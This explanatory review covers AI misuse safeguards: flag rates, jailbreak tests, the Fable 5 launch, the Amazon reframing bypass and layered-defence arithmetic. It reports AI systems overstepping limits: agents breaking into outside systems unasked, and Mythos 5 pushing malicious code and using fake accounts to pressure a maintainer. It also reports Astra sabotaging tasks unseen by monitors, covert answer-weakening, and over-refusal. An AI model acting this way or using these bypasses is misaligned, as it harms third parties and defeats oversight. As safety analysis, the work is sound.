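The final system's flag rate of 0.05% is about a third lower than the 0.073% that Anthropic's later version of the old design refused on real traffic, and somewhat higher than the rate of either the exchange classifier or the two-stage system. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% that Sharma and colleagues reported, which suggests a sevenfold improvement, but the older figure came from a different version of the filter and a sample of only 5,000 conversations.

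A rate of 0.05% still means 500 flagged requests per million. Some of these are presumably real attempts at misuse rather than false positives. The false positives are also spread unevenly across users, because most people never ask about toxins or viruses. Sharma and colleagues found that their filters increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. A system with a low average rate could therefore still block a virologist often.

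### Tests by the UK AI Security Institute

Anthropic designed, ran and graded its own bounty tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested safeguards from several companies. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares how long the institute's experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse. They needed 10 minutes for one leading system, because a publicly known attack worked. Another, released six months later, took them more than seven hours and required a new attack. UK AISI expects a novice to take far longer.

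This forty-fold increase is the best independent evidence that safeguards have improved, but it is based on one team's time on only two systems. UK AISI also found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested by then. These jailbreaks drew out forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

Protection was also very uneven. Simple, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. Within one system, attacks on topics other than biology were often much easier, partly because companies build some filters for only one kind of misuse. Davies (2025), in *State of Jailbreaks*, reports that attacks took about five hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. This comparison is better evidence of the value of safeguards than the change over time, because a more capable model cannot explain the difference. However,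 it does not isolate the effect of the filters, because companies may also train their models harder to refuse questions about biological weapons.

UK AISI found hardly any link between a model's general ability and its resistance to attack. Scores on a science exam explained about 10% of the variation in how often attacks succeeded. A more capable model can even be harder to guard if it and the attacker can communicate in a language or code that a weaker filter does not understand. The institute attributes the differences between systems mostly to how much work companies put into their defences.

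Expert time is a useful measure of a filter's strength only while experts do the work by hand. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Such a tool may sharply reduce the hours a person spends on the next attack, even if the filter has not weakened.

### OpenAI's filters in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for the company's flagship model of September 2026. Fast classifiers first check whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If so, a language model trained to reason about safety identifies the answer's risk category, if any, and blocks high-risk answers. Anthropic's first stage screens for signs of harm, while OpenAI's screens mainly for topic, so a biology student's homework will often trigger OpenAI's second, more compute-intensive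 check.

Starting with GPT-5.6, OpenAI also runs classifiers on the model's activations for higher-risk uses. If these suggest that a harmful answer is coming, the system pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check decides whether to block it or let it continue. A false alarm then briefly delays the answer instead of blocking it. OpenAI has to retrain these classifiers for each model because activations differ between models.

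Four red-teaming firms attacked Astra's safeguards before its release. Unlike ordinary users, their testers could see which layer had blocked each attempt. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, which required unlocking forbidden behaviour without badly damaging the model's abilities.

OpenAI's own automated searches found new jailbreaks that drew out help with exploiting software flaws. The attacking programs had the further advantage of being able to read the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules. Part of the effort used about 200,000 GPU-hours on the model under attack alone. OpenAI says it has put fixes in place for what it found, and it expects any model of this kind to have some universal jailbreaks.

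The firms may have failed where the company succeeded because attacks take a great deal of effort or inside knowledge to find. But the firms' results don't show how much the filters contributed, because the model had also become harder to trick. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous flagship.

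SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, measured both kinds of error. With its safeguards on, Astra let through 17.1% of the biology requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, about half the 33.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol let through. However, it refused 4.7% of harmless requests, nearly five times GPT-5.6 Sol's 1%. Part of the gain in safety may come from a stricter threshold. SecureBio's questions all concern biology, so these rates indicate what a biologist might experience but are a poor guide to everyday traffic.

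These figures cannot be compared with Anthropic's because SecureBio counted single requests, Anthropic counted attacks that worked on at least six of eight questions, and OpenAI's firms reported only jailbreaks that passed the company's own severity test. A filter could look strong on one measure and weak on another. OpenAI says it is working with other companies on a common system for rating jailbreaks, which would make it possible to compare how hard their filters are to beat.

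## Filters and fallback models in public use

A public release tests a filter against a huge number of ordinary requests, as well as against people trying to break it, as in a bounty programme. The best-documented example is Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026, withdrew three days later and brought back on 1 July. Most of the figures come from Anthropic, though outside experts and news reports provide some check on them.

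### The launch of Claude Fable 5

In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations that defend important software, because the model's hacking ability was too dangerous for general release. In June, the company released one new model under two names. Claude Mythos 5 went to the same kind of organisations with its cybersecurity filters lifted, and Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong filters.

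Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to collect its answers to train a competing model. When they flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic argued in its launch post that this is far better for the user than a refusal. False positives also do less harm this way, so the company can use a stricter filter. Safe completions rest on similar reasoning, but the same model gives a more limited answer. A fallback model only protects against misuse if it can't give an attacker much help.

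Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback, a figure Fortune (2026) also reported from the company's early data. This is a share of sessions, not requests, and it averages over users who triggered fallbacks at very different rates. Fable 5 sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8, so a biologist would have triggered the filter constantly, while someone drafting contracts might never have seen it.

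According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, the classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a fallback to a weaker model. The conversation then stays with that model unless the user switches back, which may trigger the filter again because the flagged text is still there. Software that calls the model directly gets no fallback unless its developer has set one up, so one flagged web page could stop an agent halfway through a long task.

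Anthropic also began keeping all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. One purpose is to catch attacks spread over many requests, such as the mosaic prompts that Glukhov and colleagues describe.

### Four classes of cyber request

Cybersecurity is hard to filter because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. After Fable 5's return in July, Anthropic published the four classes that its classifiers are trained to distinguish:

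| Class | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, spreading malicious software | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Breaking into a client's network to test it, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block until Anthropic can limit access to trusted users |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other models can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
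| Benign use | Debugging, fixing simple or known flaws, analysing logs | Allow, though the filter will block some by mistake |

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in software to do something the software's owner did not intend. Anthropic classifies some common defensive techniques as prohibited use because it judges that they help attackers much more than defenders.

Anthropic calls the precaution in the third row a "safety margin". Suppose a classifier scores each request from 0 to 1, and harmful requests should score at least 0.6. If the threshold is 0.6, a harmful request that the classifier mistakenly scores at 0.4 gets through. A threshold of 0.3 catches it, along with every harmless request that scores between 0.3 and 0.6. The margin also makes jailbreaks harder, because a disguised request has to score below 0.3, rather than 0.6, to get through. Anthropic made the margin larger for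 Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would block many more harmless requests.

A filter has trouble telling the two dual-use classes apart. Whether only Fable 5 could find a flaw depends on the flaw, which nobody knows until the model has found it. Two users can make the same request about different code, and one answer may be routine while the other is dangerous. The boundary between the classes also moves whenever another company releases a better model.

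### Hidden limits on AI development

One of Fable 5's restrictions was originally hidden from users. If the system detected a request about advanced AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models, it weakened the answer without telling the user. Anthropic disclosed this in a paragraph of its *System Card* (2026), a 319-page safety document, and estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, describes how researchers accused the company of sabotage within hours of the launch. The critics included people who usually support Anthropic's safety work.

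Anthropic reversed the policy the next day and apologised. Flagged requests would now go visibly to Opus 4.8. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that attackers can probe a visible safeguard by changing a request until the notice disappears, so the safeguard has to be robust, which takes time to build. The company added that a hidden safeguard can target fewer requests and so cause fewer false positives.

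The security argument for hiding the limits is reasonable, since a refusal tells an attacker that the last attempt failed. But hiding them also harmed people whom the filter never flagged. A researcher who knows that the model sometimes gives deliberately poor answers has to wonder whether each disappointing answer is one of them, and might abandon a good idea as a result. The 0.03% estimate doesn't include this harm. The case resembles one in which a system replaces an agent's action without informing the agent, except that here a person was relying on the result.

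### The Amazon bypass

Before the launch, a bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours of testing, though UK AISI had made progress towards one in a short test. The finding that led to Fable 5 being taken offline was much narrower than a universal jailbreak.

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's main investors, gave Fable 5 code with known security flaws. The model refused to review the code for security problems, but it complied when they presented the work as an ordinary repair job. It had to find the flaws to repair them, and an attacker would also want to find them. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

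Amazon told Anthropic promptly, according to Fortune (2026), and its chief executive then raised the matter with the White House. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

Before the government lifted the controls on 30 June, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Poireault's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (2026) reports the same figure. But the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic gave no figure for this increase, so the effect on ordinary work is unknown. The 99% figure also applies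 only to the reported technique, and an attacker could try a variation.

### Dangerous failure or breach of the margin

The US government treated the bypass as a dangerous failure. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports this account and Amodei's reply that the bypass was narrow. She also cites a report that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used it. The evidence for that suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised it with the company.

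Part of the government's case does not depend on the suspicion. A filter has failed if a simple change of wording gets a forbidden task through, and the model behind this filter had exceptional hacking ability. An official told reporters that other models on the market did not pose the same risk because none was as capable as Mythos.

Anthropic believes the researchers only got into the safety margin. It found that less capable models, including Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. The company had made much the same case to officials during the dispute, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

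Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, reviewed Amazon's report at Anthropic's request and agreed. She argued that defenders need a model to repair flaws, explain the repairs and write tests for them (Kahn, 2026, *‘Fix this code’*). She thought that nobody could meaningfully fix the bypass and that trying would only make the model worse for defence. About 100 security professionals said in an open letter against the export controls that other models could review code in a similar way.

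The comparison with weaker models is the best evidence in the dispute, and it strongly suggests that the answers Amazon obtained gave attackers nothing new. But the test code contained known flaws, so the test could not show whether the same wording would also make Fable 5 find a flaw that no other model could. Answering that would require trying the technique on code with very well-hidden flaws and comparing the results with those of Mythos 5. If Fable 5 found as many flaws as Mythos 5, the filter had failed badly, but if it found only the easy ones, Anthropic's description is right.

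The filter's later history partly supports Moussouris. Anthropic blocked the technique, but the new classifier also interfered with routine coding, much as she had predicted. The classes that Anthropic published after the dispute list "fixing simple or already identified vulnerabilities" as benign use. By that standard, the new classifier sometimes blocks work that it should allow.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

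The two sides had no shared way to describe how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since drafted one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four points:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
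- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

Assessors add up a jailbreak's scores to get a provisional level. They can raise this level, for example if the developer can't fix the problem soon, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

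Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw just before it became public would have scored high, but the same jailbreak would be CJS-0 today because every security scanner detects the flaw.

Based on Anthropic's evidence, the Amazon bypass would also score CJS-0, even though it was easy to find and use. Whether that score is right depends on the question the Amazon test left open. The scale is designed to score the technique, but assessors usually have only the outputs that somebody happened to obtain. If those outputs come from easy examples, assessors will underestimate the capability gain, and a score of zero for capability gain ends the assessment.

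A score can also fall without the world becoming safer. If an open-weight model becomes able to find a certain type of flaw, a jailbreak that gets Fable 5 to find it becomes less serious on this scale, even though attackers as a group have become more capable. The scale is sensible for deciding which jailbreak a company should fix first, but it would be a poor guide for a government deciding how much hacking ability is too much.

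Adding the scores also has a drawback, because a secret jailbreak that greatly helps experts can get the same total as a public one that helps a little. Assessors can correct for this by raising the level, but the result then depends on judgement, which is what the disagreement in June was about.

### Why most flags are false

Because harmful requests are rare, even a good filter flags mostly harmless ones. Let h be the share of sessions that are harmful, c the share of those that the filter catches and f the share of all sessions that it flags. Then

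share of flags that are correct = c × h / f

If one session in 10,000 is harmful and the filter flags 5% of sessions, the maximum Anthropic gave at launch, a million sessions would include 100 harmful ones and produce 50,000 flags. Even if the filter caught every harmful session, only 0.2% of its flags would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, one session in 40 would have to be harmful, which is hard to believe of a product people use mostly for office work and programming.

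Even a much better classifier would mostly flag harmless sessions. If it wrongly flags only one harmless session in 1,000 and catches 95 of the 100 harmful ones, about 91% of its roughly 1,095 flags are for people who did nothing wrong.

A single flag is therefore very weak evidence against a user. Sending the request to a weaker model is a proportionate response, while closing the account would usually punish an innocent person. A second check has a much easier task because 9% of the sessions it examines are harmful, up from 0.01%. If it also catches 95% of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, it will flag 90 harmful sessions and 10 harmless ones. This assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, and the second adds little if, for example, both react to the word "virus".

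Anthropic charges for some flagged requests even if the model produces no output, to make coordinated attacks on the filters more expensive. The charges apply to requests flagged for biology, AI development or attempts to copy the model, the categories where the company says its false positive rates were lowest in September 2026. But if harmful requests are as rare as in the example, honest users will still pay most of these charges.

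### The August biology update

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, because it believed the model could give serious help to someone developing a biological weapon. On 7 August it narrowed the filter. The team rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new examples. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the changes cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests.

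Most of the benefit goes to patients, students and doctors, who can now ask Fable 5 about symptoms or laboratory results. Requests on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Claude Opus 5. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) also reports that the filter still blocks dual-use work. Anthropic says that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research. Its post gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug whose development required isolating toxic parts of snake venom. A filter that checks only the request would have trouble telling such a project from an attempt to make a poison.

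The 85% figure leaves out how many harmful requests the new filter misses. Anthropic says that it checked that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use content, but it gives no rate for either version. The number of fallbacks reveals almost nothing about this, because harmful requests are such a small part of the total. Suppose that 50 of a million sessions are attempts to get help with a biological weapon:

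| | Fallbacks | Harmful sessions caught | Harmful sessions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old filter | 10,000 | 49 | 1 |
| New filter, if it is as strict on real danger | 1,500 | 49 | 1 |
| New filter, if it has become lax | 1,500 | 25 | 25 |

Both versions of the new filter cut fallbacks by 85%, but one misses 25 times as many harmful sessions. Anthropic could publish a miss rate on a fixed set of test requests without revealing the requests, although the rate in real use would remain uncertain.

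In the August post, Anthropic uses "false positive" to mean a flag on content outside the classifier's intended scope. A vaccine researcher's harmless question about a dangerous virus is within that scope, so blocking it would not count as a false positive. If Anthropic used the same definition in September, the filter could block most legitimate virologists and still have the low false positive rate the company reported for biology.

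The same definition helps explain how Anthropic could choose a wider safety margin for the cybersecurity filter on Fable 5.1, the next version, and still report fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. It chose the wider margin because the model's hacking ability had increased. Better classifiers could produce both results, but so could a change in what the company intends to block, and users would notice only that requests were blocked. Anthropic also found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1, which doesn't rule out one at the next level down on its scale.

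### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI faced a similar decision about GPT-6 Astra, its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its own risk framework. This rating means that, with the right tools, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model to the public but restricted its most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* describes the public version as limited to defensive tasks, such as reviewing code for security, and blocked from creating exploits.

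Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers outside the model and passes flagged requests to a weaker model. OpenAI also uses external classifiers, but it has put more work into the model's own refusals. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company trained Astra to refuse a wider range of requests when the system marks an account as high-risk. OpenAI also monitors those accounts across several conversations. If harmful requests are much more common among marked accounts, a stricter threshold for them catches more harmful requests per honest user it annoys than it would across all accounts. The weakness of this approach is that an attacker can open a new account that hasn't been marked.

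OpenAI also added a monitor for the agent's own behaviour, after OpenAI agents working on a hacking evaluation broke into another organisation's systems without any user asking them to. Classifiers check Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools, and can stop a task that seems to exceed what the user authorised. In ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API stops without that option.

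OpenAI warns that these checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long agent tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. The announcement gives no rate to compare with Anthropic's 5%. Tests also showed a weakness in the monitor. When instructed to evade monitoring, Astra sometimes sabotaged a task without being caught, and it was better than its predecessor at controlling what its written reasoning revealed.

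### Looser filters for verified users

Both companies have found that a filter strict enough for the public is too strict for many professionals. Anthropic explains in its account of high-risk dual use that a legitimate penetration test is distinguished from a break-in by who is doing it and with whose permission. The request usually doesn't include that information. Suppose that half of the anonymous users who ask for a working exploit are attackers, compared with one in 1,000 of the employees of vetted security firms who ask. The two groups may send the same words, so even a filter that interpreted text perfectly could not treat both correctly based on the text alone.

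The usual solution is a paired release, in which the public and a group of verified users get the same model with different filters. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were such a pair. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biologists that removed the biology filters but kept the cybersecurity ones, so that each group would get only the capabilities its work required. Using different filters is more precise than training two models, and the company can reverse it by changing a setting.

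By November the arrangement had become routine. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 again share an underlying model, and Fable keeps strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Organisations can apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program, both of which Anthropic had recently expanded. OpenAI plans to widen defenders' access to Astra's advanced abilities through its own programme, Daybreak.

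Fallbacks have also spread to cheaper models as those became more capable. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 answers biology questions itself, while Opus 5.5 passes dual-use ones to Opus 5. In cybersecurity, both pass higher-risk requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 5 is therefore a fallback in biology but needs one itself in cybersecurity. With each new generation, Anthropic must judge again which older model is harmless enough to be the fallback, and a mistake would undermine every filter that relies on that model.

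Verification makes safety depend less on the filter and more on the approved users. A thief who takes over an approved account, or a dishonest employee at an approved firm, faces much weaker defences than a member of the public. But there are fewer approved accounts, so the company can watch them more closely. Verification also disadvantages people outside large institutions. An independent researcher who finds flaws in open-source software may do as much good as a security firm but find it harder to prove.

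When the government's export controls required Anthropic to exclude foreign nationals, the company couldn't verify its users' nationalities and had to exclude everybody. Mythos 5, which had a short list of known users, became available again to some US organisations on 26 June, several days before Fable 5.

### The model without its filters

Paired releases depend on filters leaving a model's abilities intact, so the model can still use those abilities when the filters are off. In a July 2026 test, UK AISI gave Mythos 5 internet access with the cybersecurity safeguards switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI described the episode in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) and said that no harm resulted.

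Anthropic prohibits spreading malicious software by corrupting a program that other people use, so Fable 5's classifiers are supposed to block it. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, so both had the ability, and only the filters and the model's own training kept the public from using it. The filters were off during the test, so it does not show that they would have failed. The model chose the attack itself, without a malicious user, which is a problem for the verified organisations that run it without filters and have to rely on sandboxes, permissions and close supervision.

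OpenAI's models show the same gap between ability and access. In December 2026, UK AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that both models, with safeguards off, had taken over a hardened simulated company network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, typically needed $168 of computation. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models some extra initial access, so a real target would probably be harder.

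## Expert surveys, risk models and safety cases for layered defences

Every safeguard described so far has either failed in tests or depends on conditions that a developer can't fully guarantee, which is the main argument for defence in depth. The approach is common in industries where one accident can kill many people. Nuclear plant operators, for instance, try to keep the plant running reliably, but they also monitor it constantly and prepare emergency plans in case something fails. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) explains the idea with the "Swiss cheese model" of accidents, in which each protection is a slice of cheese, its weaknesses are the holes, and an accident happens only when holes in every slice line up.

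In theory, layering defences can reduce risk enormously. Dung and Mai imagine ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. But if the techniques always fail together, the chance of disaster is still 10%, the same as with one technique.

### How companies choose their layers

According to the Frontier Model Forum, developers choose layers of defence based on how they release a model, who might misuse it and how much loss of usefulness they can accept. For example, a model that reliably refuses harmful requests may need fewer restrictions on who can use it. In June 2025 the Forum wrote that developers "rely more heavily on post-deployment mitigations", such as filters, monitoring and access controls, than on limiting what models know, because developers can implement and assess these mitigations more reliably.

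In documents from 2026, the safeguards for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra are still mostly classifiers, monitoring and verified access, alongside trained refusals. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) also finds that the field increasingly relies on mechanisms outside the model. Open-weight models are an exception, because users can leave those mechanisms out. Companies disclose little about how they filter training data, so they may rely on filtering more than their documents suggest.

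International safety guidance used in other industries, as Ziosi and colleagues explain, ranks inherently safe design first, guards and protective devices second, and instructions to users last, because a safe design usually stays safe while a guard can break or be removed. By this ranking, training a model without hazardous knowledge should come before filtering its answers. But the ranking assumes that the safe design works. Unlearning is often easy to reverse, and public tests of filtering training data have covered only small models. For a hosted model, there may be better evidence for a filter that has withstood thousands of hours of attack.

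### The arithmetic of shared failures

Suppose a filter on requests, the model's own refusals and a filter on answers each miss 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.1% of attacks (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001) get past all three.

Now suppose that 5% of attacks exploit a weakness that all three layers share, while each layer still misses 10% of attacks overall. Each layer then misses about 5.3% of the other attacks, and about 0.01% of all attacks beat all three layers without using the shared weakness. In total, about 5% of attacks get through, 50 times as many as before. Testing any single layer would show a 10% miss rate in both cases.

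Eslamimehr (2026), in *SAGE*, proves the general rule. Let γ be the share of attacks that can defeat every layer at once, and let ε₁, ε₂ and ε₃ be the layers' miss rates on the other attacks. If the layers fail independently on those, then

share that gets through ≤ γ + (1 − γ) × ε₁ × ε₂ × ε₃

Adding layers shrinks only the second term. The table assumes that each layer misses 10% of attacks overall:

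| Attacks that beat every layer | Three layers let through | Four layers let through |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 1% | 1.07% | 1.01% |
| 5% | 5.01% | 5.00% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

A developer who doesn't know how much the layers' failures overlap can rely only on the last row, where the stack is no better than its best layer. If the layers share a 5% weakness, halving it helps more than adding any number of layers that also have it.

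Eslamimehr lists shared training data, base models, policy definitions and infrastructure as reasons defences fail together. Two classifiers trained on the same examples may both miss a disguise that the examples lack. If a policy leaves out a dangerous topic, no filter built from that policy will block it. Infrastructure can matter as much as the models. The software fault that let text through after a flag in Anthropic's early prototype would have weakened any classifier that relied on the same cut-off.

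People can also be a common cause of failure. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) recommends separating the red team from the people who build the safeguards, so that both groups are less likely to overlook the same thing. Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for aligning AI systems and tentatively concluded that many share failure modes, such as a developer's unwillingness to spend money or give up performance for safety. Their analysis is theoretical and doesn't cover filters, but the same unwillingness could lead a company to loosen every filter at once. Dung and Mai also suggest that a less reliable technique can deserve more research than a more reliable one if it fails in different conditions.

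Even layers with nothing in common can miss the same attacks, because some attacks are harder for every layer to catch. Suppose that two layers catch all of the easy half of attacks and that each independently misses 20% of the hard half. Each layer misses 10% of attacks overall, but both miss 2%, twice the 1% predicted by multiplying their overall miss rates.

### How often real layers fail together

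Yang (2026), who developed AgentTrust, the checker for agents' commands, measured this overlap in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*. The study tested the checker's written rules and four language-model judges on 560 dangerous actions. The rules missed 13.4% of the actions and one judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if the layers were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would have missed 1.1% together if they were independent, but they missed 5.2%.

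Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(P) / ln(g)

P is the share of dangerous actions that every layer misses, and g is the geometric mean of the layers' separate miss rates. For the two judges, ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of a layer. When only an outright block counts as a catch, all four judges together were equivalent to 1.65 layers, while the rules plus any one judge were equivalent to 1.86 to 2.09. Using judges from different companies hardly helped, since an OpenAI model and a DeepSeek model together were equivalent to only 1.26 layers.

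A layer's accuracy on its own was a poor guide to how much it added to the other layers. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's misses by a fifth, but caught nothing that a group of three judges would have missed. One judge also looked much better than it was because it referred 47 dangerous actions to a human. It missed 1.4% of actions if those referrals count as catches and 9.8% if they don't. A company that relies on the 1.4% figure needs somebody to review the referrals.

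The good result for rules plus a judge comes from a narrow test. No one was trying to get past the layers, and Yang had tuned or patched the rules using most of the test actions. In an unfamiliar field, the rules missed 53% of dangerous actions. On another team's collection of risky commands, the failures of rules and judges were only about halfway from completely shared to independent. Yang reports that the main test detected no correlation but does not call the layers independent.

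In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, an open-weight model from 2023, against attackers that adapted to the defences. The attackers tried to draw out answers to 100 harmful requests. Without safeguards, they succeeded on 74% of requests. A guard model, which classifies requests and answers, cut this to 3%, while five of the other six safeguards made no measurable difference. With all seven in place the rate was 2.3%, so the guard model accounted for nearly all of the reduction. A different type of attack got past the guard model 19% of the time, a weakness that a company running only the first test would have missed.

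Without the guard model, the other six layers let through 57%, compared with 65% for the best of them alone. Alotaibi and Ahmed had predicted 47% by counting the requests on which separate attacks had beaten every layer. They conclude that testing layers separately makes a stack look stronger than it is.

Part of that gap probably comes from luck in the attacks. Two runs against the unprotected model each succeeded on about 74% of requests, but their correlation was only 0.62, so both succeeded on about 67%. By the same counting method, two layers that do nothing would therefore appear to give some protection. Their advice to attack the assembled stack is sound in any case.

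Their data also support the point about hard and easy attacks. No pair of safeguards clearly failed together more often than two runs of the attack succeeded together without any safeguard. Some requests drew a harmful answer more easily than others, and this explained 71% of the association between failures of safeguards other than the guard model. On Llama-2, which refuses more readily, it explained only 34%.

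Stacking the layers led to more refusals of harmless requests than the separate tests predicted. The unprotected model refused 8% of the harmless counterparts of the harmful requests. Adding up the refusals of the separate layers gave 60%, but the full stack refused 83%, including 23 prompts that every layer had accepted alone. Some layers rewrite the prompt or change the model's instructions, which alters what the next layer receives. Commercial filters are much better than the ones tested, so these rates don't apply to them, but their layers could interact in the same way.

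Feedback can also help an attacker. Suppose each of three independent layers lets through one in ten variations of an attack. An attacker who learns only that an attempt failed needs about 1,000 tries on average to beat all three. An attacker who can see which layer blocked the attempt, and keep each trick that works while looking for the next, needs about 30. Alotaibi and Ahmed cite a 2026 attack that defeated a pipeline by breaking its stages one at a time in this way.

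### A formally specified design

Eslamimehr uses the rule about shared failures in a complete design, also called SAGE, which covers both a model's release and its use. Before release, the developer signs a record of the exact model, its tools, its test results for each type of risk, and the plans for monitoring and withdrawing it. The model can't be released if a required item is missing, a risk exceeds its limit or the record has expired. Once the model is in use, several detectors score each request, and the system uses the highest score. It then considers only responses below a fixed risk ceiling and picks the one that burdens users least through lost usefulness, lost privacy and delay.

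The risk of a response is

K = (1 − ε) × expected harm + ε × worst possible harm

where harm runs from 0 to 1 and ε allows for the detectors being wrong about the situation. Suppose that the detectors put the expected harm of an answer at 0.001, the worst possible harm is 1 and ε is 0.05. K is then about 0.051, nearly all of it from the allowance. With a ceiling of 0.01, the system would withhold the answer. It would do the same for any answer whose worst case counts as total harm, however unlikely the detectors thought that was, because K could never fall below 0.05. The formula makes the developer's caution explicit, but somebody still has to choose ε and decide what the worst case is.

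Tying the evidence to an exact version is sensible because a developer can test one version and end up relying on another. In Yang's tests, the provider answered 50 of 112 batches for one judge with a different version from the one Yang had requested, and the only sign was usually an entry in the log.

The evidence for SAGE is thin. Eslamimehr tested two small, simplified versions of the design with a model checker, a program that examines every possible sequence of states. The checker confirmed, for example, that every breach leads to containment or a return to an earlier version. That result follows from how the design defines its states, and it does not measure how often a detector misses an attack.

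In an accompanying experiment, Eslamimehr sent 84 prompts to each of ten commercial models without SAGE's controls. Only 449 of the 1,588 ratings requested from automated judges succeeded. Among the eight models with enough ratings, average harmful compliance ranged from 0 to 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each model received each prompt once, and the prompts included no adaptive jailbreaks. SAGE is useful as a checklist and for its arithmetic, but nobody has shown that a system built with it stops more attacks.

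### What experts rate highly

With so little data on whole systems, expert opinion fills some of the gap. Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, asked 76 specialists about 27 measures. The specialists judged whether each would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons of mass destruction, and harmful bias. Uuk and colleagues picked out eight measures, based on these ratings and on how often experts chose each one for a preferred set of ten:

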